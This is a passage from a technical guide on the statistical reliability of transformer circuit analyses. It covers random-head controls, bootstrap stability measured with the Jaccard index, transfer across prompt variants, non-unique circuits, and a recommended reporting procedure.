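A fair control differs from the circuit only in which components it contains. It should have the same number of heads, because removing more heads usually does more damage, and they should be at the same depths, because some layers are more fragile than others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes a case where the circuit is too large for a control to match it in both size and depth.

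The study grouped heads by how well one head's output weights align with another's input weights, without running the model. In each of six models, it then ablated the group richest in induction heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. It measured in-context copying, which is how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time the block appears. As controls, it ablated random sets of heads that matched the group's head count either in each layer or only in total. The table gives the share of copying that each ablation destroyed, with the median of five sets for each control.

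| Model | Heads in group | Group | Layer-matched control | Heads shared with that control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 0 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 10 | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 0 | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 222 | 2.9% |
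| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 2 | 63.5% |

In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched control did almost as much damage as the selected group. But the group contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so there weren't enough other heads in those layers to build a separate control. Half of the control's heads came from the group itself, so the control's 90.5% is weak evidence about random heads.

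The size-matched control shares no heads with the group and destroyed only 2.9%. Each control set contains 443 of the 581 heads outside the group, so the model can lose about three quarters of its other heads and still copy. However, this control doesn't match the group's depth. The layer-matched result also suggests that the group is larger than necessary, since removing half of it along with 221 other heads did nearly as much damage as removing all of it.

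GPT-Neo has the opposite problem. Ablating its layer-matched control heads removed 97.1% of copying, even though only two of them are among the selected heads. Copying in this model is so easily disrupted that the experiment can't show whether the selected heads matter more than others, and the study reports the result as a caveat.

The median of a few controls can also hide their spread. In GPT-2 small, the study separately ablated the 24 members of the group that remain after setting aside the five induction heads and the previous-token head L4H11. This destroyed 13.5% of copying, against a control median of 5.6%, but one of the five control sets destroyed 36.1%. These 24 heads alone are therefore no better than chance on this evidence. With $m$ random sets, of which $b$ do at least as much damage as the circuit, the p-value is

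$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

With five controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the circuit's effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

### Resampling the prompts and changing the settings

Random controls show whether a particular circuit is special, but not whether the same search would find it again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search as a problem of statistical estimation. An edge $e$ has a different effect $S(e, x, x')$ for each pair of a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$. The analyst wants the average over all pairs of a certain kind, but can only estimate it from a sample:

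$$\hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i)$$

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on indirect object prompts and found that these effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. Estimating the effects with gradients added more noise. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw similar variation in the effects of whole heads.

An edge's average effect can be reliable even when the effect varies widely between prompts, because the standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If the effect has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02 with 100 prompts, as large as the mean, but 0.002 with 10,000.

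The noise that remains in the scores can change which edges are selected. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit, with true average effects of 0.050 and 0.046 and a standard error of 0.004 each. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher in about one sample in four. A ranking of thousands of edges contains many such near ties, so circuits from different samples can differ considerably even when the scores have changed little.

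To measure the effect on finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They did this for indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They also tried paraphrased prompts, different corruptions, medians in place of means, and several variants of edge attribution patching. The measure of agreement was the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

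$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The circuits changed substantially under nearly all of these variations. In one bootstrap experiment, EAP-IG's circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. These circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts (a circuit error of 0.440). Circuits with that much error would fail a test of faithfulness, and their instability is weaker evidence about circuits that pass one. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the greater-than task, no method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

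The Jaccard index should also be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the edges have an expected index of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them. An index of 0.56 is therefore far above chance for small circuits but much closer to it for large ones.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

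Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but if the model handles different prompts in different ways, the result is only a more precise average over different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested for this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by changing the prompts while keeping the task the same. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect object prompts with three people instead of two, or with single letters in place of names. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges and tested it on other variants.

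Let $C_i$ be the circuit found on variant $i$, $D_j$ the test prompts of variant $j$, and $f$ the faithfulness ratio. Rai and colleagues say that a transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails if

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

The noise floor $\epsilon_j$ is an estimate of how much the faithfulness of $C_j$ could differ through resampling alone. It is the 95th percentile, over 2,000 repetitions, of the difference in faithfulness between two bootstrap samples of variant $j$'s 200 test prompts. The median floor was 0.056.

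| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total mostly reflects entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and reports what one of the boxes contains. On questions about the eighth item, Qwen2.5 7B's circuit for those questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, while its circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.27. On the indirect object task, changing names to letters caused failures in both directions in all three models tested.

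Some of these failures may come from unstable searches rather than from the model using a different mechanism. The noise floor accounts for sampling variation in the test prompts, but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Searches on two separate halves of the same variant's data gave circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The pairs that failed in both directions had lower indices, from 0.30 to 0.48.

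The criterion is also lenient, because it counts only shortfalls. The circuit for the eighth item scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, while the first item's own circuit scored 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer, even though 1.22 is further than 0.80 from the full model's value of 1.

A faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms, and you can't tell this from its score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. With plain EAP, two of nine such mixtures didn't show this pattern.

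Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. This completely separated prompts from different tasks. It also separated variants in the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, though the circuits clearly specialised in only four of those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits showed no consistently clearer pattern than those from random groups. Grouping can therefore suggest where to look for separate mechanisms, but can't show that they exist.

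### When several circuits fit equally well

A search could return the same circuit every time and still miss another that fits equally well, so repeatability is no evidence that the circuit is the only one that fits. For example, backward pruning on the invented model from earlier always keeps A and C, although B and C form a slightly better circuit of the same size.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations of a network are unique. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. According to Rai and colleagues, the 2026 study *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models.

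One reply is that faithfulness alone is too weak a criterion. In the earlier model with two identical routes to the answer, each route is a faithful circuit, but only the two together are complete. Requiring completeness as well therefore leaves one circuit instead of two competing ones.

New prompts can also separate interpretations that make the same predictions on the original data. On standard indirect object prompts, "give the name that occurs once" and "give the name that isn't the subject of the second clause" always pick the same name. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about Mary makes both names occur twice, so only the second rule still picks a name. The errors this sentence caused are evidence that the model's mechanism is closer to the first rule.

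Another reply, which Méloux, Maniu and colleagues acknowledge, is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular list of heads is *the* mechanism.

### Roles during training and across model sizes

Descriptions of what heads do may be more repeatable than lists of heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the types of heads that support them appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads could later lose a role to other heads, and circuit size sometimes fluctuated considerably, but the overall algorithm stayed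 the same.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that circuits are unstable. When one name mover head replaces another, the Jaccard index between the two circuits falls, but their description in terms of roles stays the same. Roles are easier to match because they are less specific, so the analyst has to define them before comparing models. Otherwise almost any two circuits can be described in similar terms.

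The importance of the same role can also vary greatly from one model to another. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced copying by 60.8% in GPT-2 small, but by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large.

### A short procedure

The following steps cover the main risks for a circuit of heads and MLP blocks.

1. Set aside test prompts before the search begins. If the prompts come from templates, keep whole templates for testing, because prompts from one template are not independent.
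2. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples of the remaining prompts, keeping each clean prompt with its corrupted partner. Repeat the entire search on each sample, including the choice of circuit size. If that takes too much computation, compare circuits from several random halves of the data.
3. Score every resulting circuit on the test prompts. Report the median faithfulness and the range that contains the middle 95% of scores, along with the average Jaccard index and its chance level.
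4. Report how often each component was selected. Check pairs as well, because two redundant heads may each appear in half of the circuits and never together. A cutoff on frequency would discard both.
5. Draw at least 99 random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks in each layer, excluding the circuit's own members. If a layer has too few other heads, report the overlap and add a control matched only in size. Give the full range of the controls' results and the p-value.
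6. Test the circuit on at least one new wording and one new kind of corrupted prompt, and report these scores separately. An average over all versions can hide a complete failure on one of them.

The interval in step 3 reflects uncertainty from sampling prompts, but not from the choice of search method, replacement value or output measure. The analyst should therefore repeat the search under a few reasonable alternatives and report each result.
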